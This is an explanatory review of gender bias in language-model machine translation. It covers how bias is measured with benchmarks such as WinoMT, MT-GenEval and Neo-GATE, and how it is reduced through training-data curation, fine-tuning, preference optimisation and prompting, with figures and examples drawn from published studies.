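# Reducing gender bias in language-model translation with curated training data and prompts

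## Gender in translation and how errors are measured

Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic tendency to choose one gender's word forms, or stereotyped forms, without support from the source text. A biased system might use a masculine word for nearly every English "doctor" and a feminine word for nearly every "nurse". Researchers have known of the problem for more than a decade. It persists in large language models, which are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and have become the leading tools for machine translation.

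The cause lies partly in grammar. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) explain in *ConGA* that languages differ in where they express gender. Finnish and Hungarian have no gender in their nouns or pronouns. English nouns are mostly genderless too, but English pronouns distinguish "he" from "she". In Italian and Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine, and articles, adjectives and many participles must agree with it. The gender of a word for an object, such as a table, is purely grammatical, but the gender of a word for a person normally matches that person's own. Anyone translating from English into Spanish therefore has to specify a person's gender, which the English often leaves out.

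Take "The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure", adapted from an example by Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. Here is a correct Spanish translation, with every word that marks a person's gender in bold:

> **La doctora** le pidió a **la enfermera** que le ayudara con el procedimiento.

The English has one gendered word, "her", while the Spanish has four. None of the four translates "her", which becomes *le*, a pronoun with the same form for men and women. A male doctor would be *el doctor* and a male nurse *el enfermero*. Adjectives describing the doctor, such as "new" or "tired", would also need a masculine or feminine ending.

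### What counts as an error

The pronoun in that sentence shows that the doctor is a woman, so *el doctor* would clearly be a mistake. Widely used products still make such mistakes. For *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues had ChatGPT translate two English sentences into Italian in September 2025. It used the feminine *la governante* for a housekeeper referred to as "he" and the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer referred to as "she".

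The source sentence doesn't reveal the nurse's gender, so *la enfermera* and *el enfermero* are both acceptable, and a single translation cannot show that a system is biased. In *Overview of the Shared Task on Machine Translation Gender Bias Evaluation*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) call a system biased in such ambiguous cases only when it consistently prefers one gender across many sentences. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, Vanmassenhove (2024) gives examples of Google Translate output from Hungarian, which has one pronoun for "he", "she" and singular "they". The system used "she" for the person who is beautiful, sews and cooks, and "he" for the person who is clever, does research and makes a lot of money. Each English sentence is acceptable by itself, but the pattern is biased. The most common pattern is a masculine default, the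 use of masculine forms whenever the source gives no gender.

A stricter standard for ambiguous sources requires neutral wording. Translators can often avoid marking gender, for example by writing *hay pensionistas que...* ("there are pensioners who...") in Spanish instead of *los pensionistas* ("the pensioners", masculine). Under this standard, any masculine or feminine form for a person of unknown gender is an error, even if the system balances the two evenly.

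For a non-binary person, masculine and feminine forms are both wrong, so balancing the two doesn't help. A translator can instead use gender-neutral wording or a new word ending, called a neomorpheme, such as *-e* in Spanish or *-ə* in Italian (*scienziatə*, "scientist"). In *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) point out that neutral rewording can be long-winded and hides a person's gender, which some people use the new endings to express openly. There are several competing sets of endings, and none is standard. The correct translation therefore depends on the person's preference, which the translator needs to know.

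### Where developers and users can intervene

A language model's handling of gender can change at each stage of training, and with the prompt. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good answers, or pairs of better and worse answers. After that the model's weights (its internal numbers) stay fixed, and only the prompt, the text the model receives when it translates, can vary. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed one model, OLMo 3, through its training. Each version wrote English stories about workers whose gender the prompt left out. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after fine-tuning on instructions,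 2.8 times after training on preferences and 3.1 times after a last round of reinforcement learning. The instruction data held only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too few to explain the shift. The study tested storytelling rather than translation, and the skew towards women is the reverse of what translation studies find, but it does show that later training can change a model's gender assumptions a great deal.

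Two remedies follow from these stages. Data curation means selecting, balancing, correcting, tagging or generating a model's training examples. Prompting means steering the trained model with instructions, context or worked examples. The two are connected because training also determines how well a model follows a prompt.

### WinoMT, delta G and delta S

Researchers compare remedies by counting errors, most often with WinoMT, a test that Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019. It has 3,888 English sentences like the one about the doctor, each with a pronoun that refers to a person in a named occupation. The set is nearly balanced between men and women, and between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. After a system translates the sentences, one program finds the Spanish or Italian words for the person, and another identifies their gender. No human translation is needed. On a sample,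 this procedure agreed with human annotators 87% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

Gender accuracy is the share of sentences in which the person comes out with the right gender. Two further figures describe how the errors fall:

ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

ΔS = accuracy(stereotypical roles) − accuracy(anti-stereotypical roles)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For masculine forms, precision is the share of people rendered as men who really are men, and recall is the share of men whom the system rendered as men. (Stanovsky and colleagues computed delta S from F1 as well; later work generally uses accuracy.)

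Suppose a system translates 100 sentences, 50 about men and 50 about women, with these results:

| | Rendered masculine | Rendered feminine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 men | 45 | 5 |
| 50 women | 25 | 25 |

Accuracy is 70%. For masculine forms, precision is 45/70 and recall is 45/50, which gives an F1 of 0.75. For feminine forms, precision is 25/30 and recall is 25/50, which gives an F1 of 0.625. Delta G is the difference, 0.125, or 12.5 points. If half the sentences show stereotypical roles, and the system gets 42 of those 50 right but only 28 of the 50 anti-stereotypical ones, Delta S is 84% − 56%, or 28 points.

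The example also shows that delta G can be small even when the accuracy gap is large. The system gets 90% of the men right and 50% of the women, a gap of 40 points. Delta G is much smaller because the 25 women rendered as men also lower masculine precision.

Delta S also needs to be read alongside accuracy, because it can make a less accurate model look fairer. Manna and colleagues tested translation into Italian with Llama 2, a general model, and TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 with extra training for translation. TowerInstruct scored 58.6% on WinoMT overall, with 75.9% on stereotypical roles and 49.7% on anti-stereotypical ones, giving a delta S of 26.2. Llama 2 had a lower delta S, 24.7, even though it did worse on both sets, with 64.8% and 40.1%. It gave the right form to only 9.9% of women in anti-stereotypical jobs, compared with 40.9% for TowerInstruct. Saunders and Byrne (2020),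 in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, had warned that low accuracy can skew delta S. They added that large negative values are as undesirable as large positive ones, since they mean a bias towards feminine or anti-stereotypical forms.

A system can also get the gender right without using the pronoun. If it always translates "librarian" as the feminine *la bibliotecaria*, it will be correct for every female librarian. Manna and colleagues therefore also score pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and give credit only if both translations are correct. On this measure, TowerInstruct drops to 36.7% and Llama 2 to 13.1%.

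### MT-GenEval

The sentences in WinoMT come from templates and sound like it. Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022), in *MT-GenEval*, instead took English sentences from Wikipedia and had professionals translate them into eight languages. Each test sentence has a reference translation with the right gender and one with the wrong gender, alike in everything else. The check compares sets of words:

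wrong-gender words = words of the wrong-gender reference − words of the correct reference

A translation fails if it contains any wrong-gender word. For a sentence about a male librarian hit by a car, the correct Spanish reference has *bibliotecario* and *atropellado* ("run over"), and the incorrect reference has *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. A translation that contains either feminine word fails.

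The test has two parts. One contains 600 segments in which every sentence is paired with a gender-swapped version, and a system gets credit only if it gets both right. The other has 1,100 segments in which the clue to the person's gender is in an earlier sentence. On the second part, the automatic verdicts matched human ones fairly well, with F-scores between 0.80 and 0.89 depending on the language. The automatic check's weakness is that it misses synonyms, such as a feminine word that appears in neither reference.

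### Tests for neutral forms

WinoMT counts a translation with no recognisable gender as an error, and MT-GenEval does not flag it, so measuring neutral output requires a different test. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) describes one, mGeNTE, which has 1,500 sentences from European Parliament proceedings for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half the English sentences leave gender open and should be translated neutrally. The other half specify gender and should be translated with the matching gendered forms, so a system that neutralises everything cannot score well.

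Matching words against a reference translation would not work, because there are too many ways to translate a sentence neutrally. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, their wordings were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases. Savoldi and colleagues therefore used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge each output, counting a translation as neutral only if it referred to every person in neutral terms. GPT-4o's judgments matched human labels for 92% of 1,000 outputs. The five models tested could usually identify when a sentence called for neutral language, but they often produced a gendered translation anyway.

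Neo-GATE, by Piergentili and colleagues, covers the new word endings. It has 841 English sentences with Italian references in which placeholders stand for the endings, so a researcher can fill in any set of them. For each word that would normally carry gender, the test lists the masculine form, the feminine form and the new one. Four figures come out of the comparison:

- coverage = listed words found in the output, in any form / all listed words
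- accuracy = listed words found with the new ending / listed words found in any form
- coverage-weighted accuracy = listed words found with the new ending / all listed words
- mis-generation = all new endings in the output − the correct ones

The Italian translation of "The department chair said they might hire new professors" has four listed words. If an output contains three of them, two with the new ending, coverage is 75%, accuracy is 67% and coverage-weighted accuracy is 50%. A new ending on *tavolo*, "table", would add to mis-generation. The English sentences leave gender open and never state that someone is non-binary, so the new endings are correct only because the prompt asks for them. Neo-GATE therefore tests gender control, a model's ability to produce the forms an instruction asks for.

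Most studies also report general quality scores. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, so one wrong gender ending barely changes the score. COMET is a family of neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) found that most metrics that score a translation without a reference, including versions of COMET, rate masculine forms higher than feminine ones when the source leaves gender ambiguous, and rate neutral translations below gendered ones.

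### Evidence from 2026

Basque has no grammatical gender, and even its pronouns are neutral, so translating from it shows which gender a system chooses by default. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) translated WinoMT into Basque, which removed the gendered pronouns and left 1,827 distinct sentences. Fifteen systems then translated these sentences into Spanish, and fourteen translated them into French. All the systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate, preferred masculine forms.

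A masculine preference might simply mirror the workforce, so Murillo and colleagues compared the output with employment figures for the Basque Country. Their score is 0 when a system uses masculine forms as often as there are men in the job, and 1 when it uses them twice as often. These are the results for Spanish in five occupations that women dominate:

| Occupation | Women in the job | Masculine score |
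|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 |

For housekeepers, masculine forms were about 24 times as frequent as the labour market would predict. Such ratios grow quickly when the expected share of men is tiny, so the ranking deserves less weight than the direction of the skew, which hardly varies. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems translated mainly as feminine. The translations partly reflected the real distribution. The correlation between their gender and the employment figures was 0.487 for GPT-5 into Spanish, the highest of all, and 0.191 for Claude Sonnet 4.

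Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, using 363 Spanish and 155 English sentence pairs that differed only in gender to see whether sentences about women get worse Basque translations. Most differences were small and not significant, and the few significant ones favored men in some cases and women in others. In 2022, Currey and colleagues had found a much larger gap in translation out of English, with commercial systems scoring clearly higher BLEU on sentences about men in seven of eight languages. But those target languages mark gender, so wrong gender endings could lower the score directly.

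Rescigno and colleagues studied how two models, TowerInstruct and an older translation model called mBART, translated English sentences from TED talks into Italian. A linguist marked each person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and then marked the gendered forms in the Italian. The researchers use "error" only for cases where the source makes the gender clear, and "bias" for cases where it doesn't.

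| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine → feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Gender kept | 277 | 253 |

When a person of ambiguous gender was assigned one, it was masculine in 86% of cases for TowerInstruct and 88% for mBART. These counts are limited because they rest on one linguist's annotation and because, for each model, nearly 500 people had no counterpart with the same label in the other language. Both models are small by present standards, and the large models in the Basque study date from 2025.

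Still, TowerInstruct was wrong in only 8 of the 285 cases in the table where the English settled the gender and the Italian expressed it, although it fails on about 40% of WinoMT. WinoMT deliberately sets stereotypes against pronouns, which ordinary talks probably do less often. Most masculine defaults in everyday text may therefore occur in ambiguous sentences, where closer attention to the source cannot help because the source does not specify the gender. Vanmassenhove similarly argues that balanced training data could help a system get a stated gender right, but would not enable it to offer several translations when the gender is unknown.

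## Curating the training data

A translation model learns which gender to use from the examples in its training data. If most of the doctors in those examples are men, it will tend to write *el doctor* even where the source uses "she". Data curation changes the examples, either before initial training or during later fine-tuning.

### Balancing masculine and feminine examples

To balance the training data, a developer starts with a collection of sentences paired with their translations. A program finds the sentences with gendered words such as "he" or "woman", and the developer removes masculine examples or adds feminine ones until the two groups are the same size.

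Training data with similar numbers of masculine and feminine sentences can still produce a biased model. Saunders and Byrne counted gendered English words in three training collections. Sentences with masculine words outnumbered those with feminine words by 2.4 to 1 in the English–German data, and by 1.8 to 1 in the English–Hebrew data, which came from TED talks. The English–Spanish data, from the United Nations, was almost balanced, at 1.1 to 1. But many of its feminine sentences contained phrases such as "empower women" or "violence against women", which don't help a model learn to translate sentences about female engineers. The model trained on this data translated people in WinoMT as men more than six times as often as women.

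The balance has to hold within each occupation, and real text rarely provides that. Developers therefore have to make the missing examples themselves.

### Gender-swapped copies

Counterfactual data augmentation makes them by copying. For every sentence about a man it adds the same sentence about a woman, and the other way round. In English, a program can do this with a short list of word pairs, turning "he is an engineer" into "she is an engineer". Spanish needs more changes, as an example from Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, shows:

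| | "The" | "engineer" | "German" | "is" | "very" | "skilled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | El | ingeniero | alemán | es | muy | experto |
| Copy | La | ingeniera | alemana | es | muy | experta |

A program that swapped only the noun would break gender agreement and produce *el ingeniera alemán es muy experto*. In Hebrew, the verb can change too.

The program that Zmigrod and colleagues built works in four steps:

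1. It analyses the sentence, recording each word's dictionary form, its gender and the word it depends on.
2. It switches the gender of one noun.
3. It works out the most probable gender for every other word, using a statistical model that scores how well linked words agree and discourages needless changes.
4. It writes each word in its new form.

On 136 Spanish sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the program got about 90% of word forms right, but it identified fewer than three quarters of the words whose gender had to change. It had trouble with sentences such as *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and writer"), where it could change *ingeniero* but leave *escritor* masculine because it could not detect that both nouns referred to the same person. Even so, the copies reduced stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages.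 Stereotyping was measured by how much more probability a model assigned to a phrase such as *el ingeniero bueno* ("the good engineer") than to its feminine counterpart.

A swapping program must also leave some words unchanged. Jain, Popovic and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP*, wrote rules for doing this in Spanish. *Creo que es correcta* ("I believe it is correct") can become *creo que es correcto*, since nothing in the sentence fixes the gender. *La solución es correcta* ("the solution is correct") must stay as it is, because *solución* is a feminine noun. *Lo siento* ("I'm sorry") must not become *la siento*. The rules produced about 2.2 million sentence pairs from film subtitles of up to ten words. The researchers checked the few thousand pairs reserved for testing and had to correct about 6% of the sentences, but there were too many training pairs to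 check.

Simple word lists do much worse. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) used 193 word pairs to swap genders in Maltese, which has a complex gender system. In a sample of 200 altered sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors. The researchers fine-tuned two Maltese models on the data anyway and measured how often each preferred a stereotypical sentence to its counterpart, where 50% means no preference. One model clearly improved, from 55.4% to 49.2%, while the other went from 51.2% to 48.8%, about as far from 50% as before. These scores don't measure whether the models picked up the bad grammar.

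Bias scores depend on the test used. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same set of texts lowered a bias score by an average of 9.9% in one test but barely changed it in another.

Swapped copies can also make a model less fluent, because they are often simpler or less natural than its original training text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) therefore had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped English sentence with more context. They then estimated how uncertain the smaller model was about each sentence's meaning by sampling several rephrasings, grouping those that meant the same, and calculating how widely the probability was spread across the groups. They discarded the 30% of sentences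 with the greatest uncertainty and fine-tuned the smaller model on the rest.

| | Prefers the stereotype (50 is ideal) | Prefers meaningful text (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT, swapping with context | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, swapping with context | 56.13 | 75.25 |

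The added context prevented most of the damage to fluency but reduced bias by only about one point more than plain swapping. BERT and GPT-2 are small, old models, and the tests were in English and involved no translation. For translation, the method would also have to keep each rewritten sentence consistent with its counterpart in the other language.

### Correcting existing translations

Many translations are wrong only in their gender forms, so a developer can correct them and train on the result. For *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021), annotators labelled the gender of the speaker and the listener in Arabic subtitles. They then rewrote each gendered sentence in the opposite gender, keeping the number of words the same, and flagged bad translations. They did not change proper names, even those with a strong gender association.

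A model can learn to make these corrections from such pairs. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (2022) describes a model that takes an Arabic sentence, including output from Google Translate, and rewrites it for any combination of male or female speaker and listener. In an error analysis, 5.5% of 26,588 rewritten sentences contained mistakes. There were 268 when both people were men and 480 when a man was addressing a woman. Training a translation model on these corrections would risk passing on this imbalance.

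The method in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) starts from an existing translation, lists all the versions that differ only in their gender endings, and uses a fine-tuned model to pick an all-masculine and an all-feminine version. Because no other wording can change, correcting the gender doesn't make the rest of the translation worse.

### Generating new examples

Developers can also have a model produce new translations. The difficulty is that the model doing the translating usually has the very bias that the new data should remove. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021) handles this with a filter:

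1. Collect source sentences that make a person's gender clear.
2. Translate them with the existing model.
3. Discard every translation that does not have the gender of the source.
4. Remove sentences at random from the larger gender group until the groups are equal.
5. Add the remaining pairs to the training data and train again.

The model therefore learns from the cases it got right. But the filter cannot supply forms the model never produces. If the model always translates "mechanic" as masculine, the filtered data will contain no feminine translations of the word.

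Some developers add information to the training examples, such as gender tags. *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2026) adds written reasoning about the gender cues.

### A small set of profession sentences

In 2020, Saunders and Byrne made what they believed was the first attempt to reduce gender bias in a translation model by fine-tuning it, rather than training a new model from scratch as earlier researchers had. They used an older kind of model that could only translate. Their training set had only 388 sentences, made by putting each of 194 professions into two versions of the template "The [profession] finished [his/her] work". The researchers machine-translated these sentences into German, Spanish and Hebrew and checked the results by hand. Fine-tuning took minutes on one graphics processor.

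For comparison, they also made gender-swapped copies of real training sentences. They swapped the gendered words in the English and had the original model translate the new sentences. The table gives accuracy on WinoMT, followed by BLEU on ordinary text:

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1 / 42.7 | 49.6 / 27.8 | 51.3 / 23.8 |
| Real sentences plus swapped copies | 64.0 / 42.5 | 52.8 / 27.7 | 48.3 / 23.8 |
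| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3 / 40.8 | 68.6 / 26.7 | 65.7 / 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, trained for longer | 85.3 / 36.5 | 72.4 / 25.3 | 72.6 / 22.5 |
| 388 sentences, elastic weight consolidation | 74.2 / 42.2 | 67.8 / 27.2 | 65.2 / 23.3 |
| Original output, rescored | 81.7 / 42.5 | 68.4 / 27.7 | 63.8 / 23.6 |

The swapped copies helped a little in German and Spanish but made results worse in Hebrew, probably in part because the original model had translated them. When Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned on unswapped English sentences with machine translations, delta G rose from 18.6 to 20.0 in German and from 15.1 to 23.0 in Hebrew, though it fell in Spanish. They suspected that the machine translations had reinforced the model's tendency to default to masculine forms.

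The 388 sentences worked far better, but the models began to forget how to translate other text. Longer training raised German accuracy to 85.3% and cost more than six BLEU points. Elastic weight consolidation limits such forgetting by adding a penalty to the training loss:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new sentences, θⱼ is one of the model's weights, and θⱼᴮ is the value of that weight before fine-tuning. Fⱼ, an estimate of Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's original abilities depend on the weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight is proportional to Fⱼ and to the square of the change, so weights that matter little for general translation can change almost freely. With the penalty, BLEU fell by only about half a point in each language, and most of the gain in gender accuracy remained.

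BLEU would not reveal every kind of forgetting in a modern language model, such as a loss of the ability to follow instructions. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) found that general methods for preventing forgetting do not preserve the ability to follow translation-specific instructions.

Rescoring is another way to protect translation quality. The original model translates the sentence first. A program then lists the other gender forms of each word, so that *der Arzt* ("the doctor", masculine) also gives *die Ärztin*, and the fine-tuned model picks the most probable combination. The fine-tuned model can change only gender forms, so its poorer general translation doesn't affect the rest of the sentence. In German and Spanish, rescoring kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from longer training and lowered BLEU by 0.2 points or less. In Hebrew, it kept 58% of the gain.

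### Translate With Care

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, studied translation into English from six languages whose pronouns have no gender: Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Their dataset has 3,950 short scenarios. Each introduces two people, typically a man and a woman, and then refers to one of them with a pronoun. There are three types:

- **Reasoning** (1,567 scenarios): the context shows who is meant. If an uncle is an astronaut and an aunt is a chef, the one who prepares food in zero gravity is "he".
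- **Bias** (1,593): the context leaves the question open, but a stereotype suggests an answer. Sally and Adam are rivals, and one of them runs faster.
- **Neutrality** (790): the context leaves the question open and no stereotype applies. Laura and Mike go shopping, and one of them buys a hat.

For the bias and neutrality scenarios, the only correct pronoun was "one", as in "One runs faster". Zahraei and Emami rejected "they" because it can be plural.

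GPT-4 wrote 3,436 of the English texts, which the researchers checked and edited, and four annotators wrote the other 514. Google Translate then put them into the six languages, and the annotators corrected the results. The training set consisted of 1,810 scenarios about people with personal names. To stop the model from relying on sentence patterns, such as which person came first, the researchers tripled the set to 5,430 by varying the order of the two people, the punctuation and the sentence structure. For example, "Liam is a pilot and Fatima is a chef" became "Fatima is a chef and Liam is a pilot". This augmentation did not swap genders, so Liam remained a male pilot.

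They used this set to fine-tune mBART-50, an older open translation model, with Turkish, Persian and Indonesian as the source languages. The test had 1,914 other scenarios. These are the shares of correct pronouns, averaged over all six languages:

| | Reasoning | Bias | Neutrality | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 57.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 35.4% |
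| mBART-50 before | 42.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| mBART-50 after | 79.3% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 87.6% |

The large gaps in the bias and neutrality columns partly reflect the scoring rule. Fine-tuning taught mBART-50 to write "one", an unusual choice in English that the other systems had not learned. But over the whole dataset, GPT-4 used "they" in 13% of the bias scenarios, so accepting "they" would have raised its score there to only about 15%. It wrote "he" in 60% and "she" in 22%, while Google Translate wrote "he" in 75% and "she" in 19%. In scenarios about leadership, "he" was 4.3 times as frequent as "she" for GPT-4 and 5.9 times for Google Translate. Even in scenarios about traits that people associate with women, "he" was 1.5 times as frequent for GPT-4 and 2.8 times for Google Translate.

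The reasoning column is a fairer comparison, since the right answer there is an ordinary "he" or "she". Fine-tuning nearly doubled mBART-50's score, but GPT-4 still scored higher. That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current large models.

The training carried over to languages the model had not seen during fine-tuning, with scores of 89.5% in Estonian and 81.7% in Azerbaijani. A version fine-tuned only on Indonesian reached 80.8% in Persian, an unrelated language with a different script. Fine-tuning again reduced general quality. On a collection of ordinary texts, COMET scores fell by between 0.14 and 0.21 in all six languages.

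### Preference pairs

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only good translations. A preference pair adds a bad one, and training makes the good translation more probable than the bad one. The masculine and feminine references in MT-GenEval already form suitable pairs, and *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues, 2026) used them for training. For example, "He participated in many campaigns and was a decorated soldier" has references containing *un soldado condecorado* and *una soldado condecorada*. If the prompt specifies feminine forms, the feminine reference is preferred and the masculine one is rejected, even though the English uses "he". The training therefore improves gender control but does not teach the model to identify a person's gender from the source.

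For each pair, the loss is:

−λ log σ(β log(p₁ / p₂)) − (1 − λ) log p₁

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the preferred translation, and p₂ the probability it gives the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β controls how strongly the ratio counts, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term shrinks as the preferred translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The second term is the usual fine-tuning loss, which keeps the model from widening the gap by making both translations less probable.

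Pairs that differ only in gender carry no information about which translation is better in other ways, and Jauregi Unanue and colleagues found that training on them could lower quality. They therefore made synthetic pairs. A large model produced several translations of each sentence in the requested gender, and an automatic metric, COMETKiwi, scored them. The best one became the new preferred translation, provided that it scored higher than the rejected reference. These are the results on MT-GenEval:

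| | Gender accuracy | COMETKiwi | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 600M, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.0% | 0.578 | 0.825 |
| NLLB 600M, original pairs | 95.9% | 0.562 | 0.820 |
| NLLB 600M, synthetic pairs | 95.3% | 0.625 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.2% | 0.618 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 8B, original pairs | 94.1% | 0.618 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 8B, synthetic pairs | 94.9% | 0.640 | 0.825 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had already brought both models to 94% accuracy, so the pairs could add little. That figure omits translations that match neither reference. The original pairs somewhat reduced the smaller model's quality and made almost no difference to Qwen3. Synthetic pairs improved both accuracy and quality. COMETKiwi rose much more than COMET, but part of its gain is to be expected because the training examples were selected using that metric.

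Using a metric to choose examples may also favor masculine translations. *Watching the Watchers* showed that most metrics of this type score feminine translations lower even when the source makes clear that the person is a woman, which can distort data filtering. A feminine candidate that has to outscore a masculine reference may therefore fail more often than a masculine candidate that has to outscore a feminine one.

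Human judgments would avoid this problem. Rescigno and colleagues propose turning their linguist's annotations into preference pairs, but they have not yet trained a model on them. For a related task, *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using GPT-4 to help create preference pairs for a model that rewrites biased sentences.

### What curation cannot fix

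When the source sentence gives no gender, curation can only change the model's default. Manna and colleagues tested Llama 2 and TowerBase, the model from which TowerInstruct was fine-tuned, on sentences without any gender cue. Both used masculine forms about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct used them much less often, but they still dominated. Perfectly balanced data might reduce masculine forms to half, but each choice of gender would still be a guess. Training the model to translate neutrally avoids the guess, if the target language has gender-neutral wording that readers will accept.

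Training on a curated set also helps less with words that the set leaves out. To see whether their model had merely memorised professions, Saunders and Byrne removed every profession that appears in WinoMT from the training sentences and added sentences about, for example, "the tall woman" instead. Accuracy still rose well above that of the original model, to 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew, but it was 4.5 to 9.2 points lower than with the full set of professions. The fine-tuned mBART-50 was right in 94% of the scenarios that annotators had written, but in only 83% of those about titles and family or social roles, such as dukes and aunts, which were missing from its training data. Most of the sets contain only masculine and feminine forms, so a model cannot learn neomorphemes from them.

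Machine-made examples can introduce new errors, and large sets can't be checked by hand. Rescigno and colleagues warn that biased translations can end up in the training data of later models and amplify the gender imbalance.

Curation requires access to a model's weights, which users of commercial translation systems usually lack. Rescoring partly solves this problem because it needs only the system's output and a second model that the user can train. Saunders and Byrne applied it to translations that four commercial systems had produced by 2019. It raised Google Translate's accuracy on WinoMT from 59.4% to 80.0% in German and from 53.1% to 68.9% in Spanish.

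## Gender instructions, cues and examples in the prompt

Prompting requires no access to a model's weights, unlike data curation. Prompts meant to reduce gender bias come in four kinds. Each sample below could accompany a request to translate "The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure" into Spanish.

| Kind of prompt | Sample |
|---|---|
| General request | Translate without gender bias. |
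| Stated gender | The doctor is a woman and the nurse is a man. Translate accordingly. |
| Worked examples | "The mechanic said she had finished the repair" → *La mecánica dijo que había terminado la reparación*. Translate the next sentence in the same way. |
| Working out who is who | First decide whom "her" refers to and what gender that person has. Then translate. |

The sample prompts give the model different amounts of information about the two people. Only the stated gender adds something new, the nurse's gender. Working out who is who can bring out the doctor's gender, which the sentence already contains. The worked example shows that a pronoun should determine the form of a job title, but it gives no information about this doctor or nurse. The general request doesn't specify what counts as bias or how to avoid it.

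### Examples for overlooked pronouns

In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) investigated why models get a person's gender wrong in translation when a pronoun makes it clear. They studied two instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and mT0 (13 billion). When translating WinoMT into Spanish, Flan-T5 got the gender right for 95% of men in stereotypical jobs but only 39% of women in anti-stereotypical ones.

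The researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each source word contributes to each word of the translation. They reported that the pronoun contributed about 14% less to a model's incorrect translations of a woman's profession than to its correct ones. The caption of their results table implies the reverse, but their text and method both depend on this reading. For men, the difference was small and its direction varied.

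If models overlook pronouns, examples in which the pronoun matters might help. Attanasio and colleagues built a few-shot prompt, meaning one with several worked examples, in four steps:

1. Find the WinoMT sentences in which the pronoun contributed least to the translation of the profession.
2. Draw four of them, spread over men and women and over stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles.
3. Translate the four by hand.
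4. Put them in front of every sentence to be translated.

For comparison, they also drew four examples at random from the same groups. These are the results for Flan-T5 on WinoMT:

| | Accuracy | Delta G | Delta S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, no examples | 65.1% | 7.2 | 35.1 |
| Spanish, random examples | 68.9% | 4.1 | 22.2 |
| Spanish, chosen examples | 72.2% | 2.1 | 19.6 |
| German, no examples | 67.5% | 2.3 | −1.2 |
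| German, random examples | 67.4% | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| German, chosen examples | 69.8% | 2.3 | −10.4 |

In Spanish, random examples alone gave more than half of the gain. In German, the chosen examples added only 2.3 points of accuracy, and delta S went from almost zero to a clear bias toward anti-stereotypical roles.

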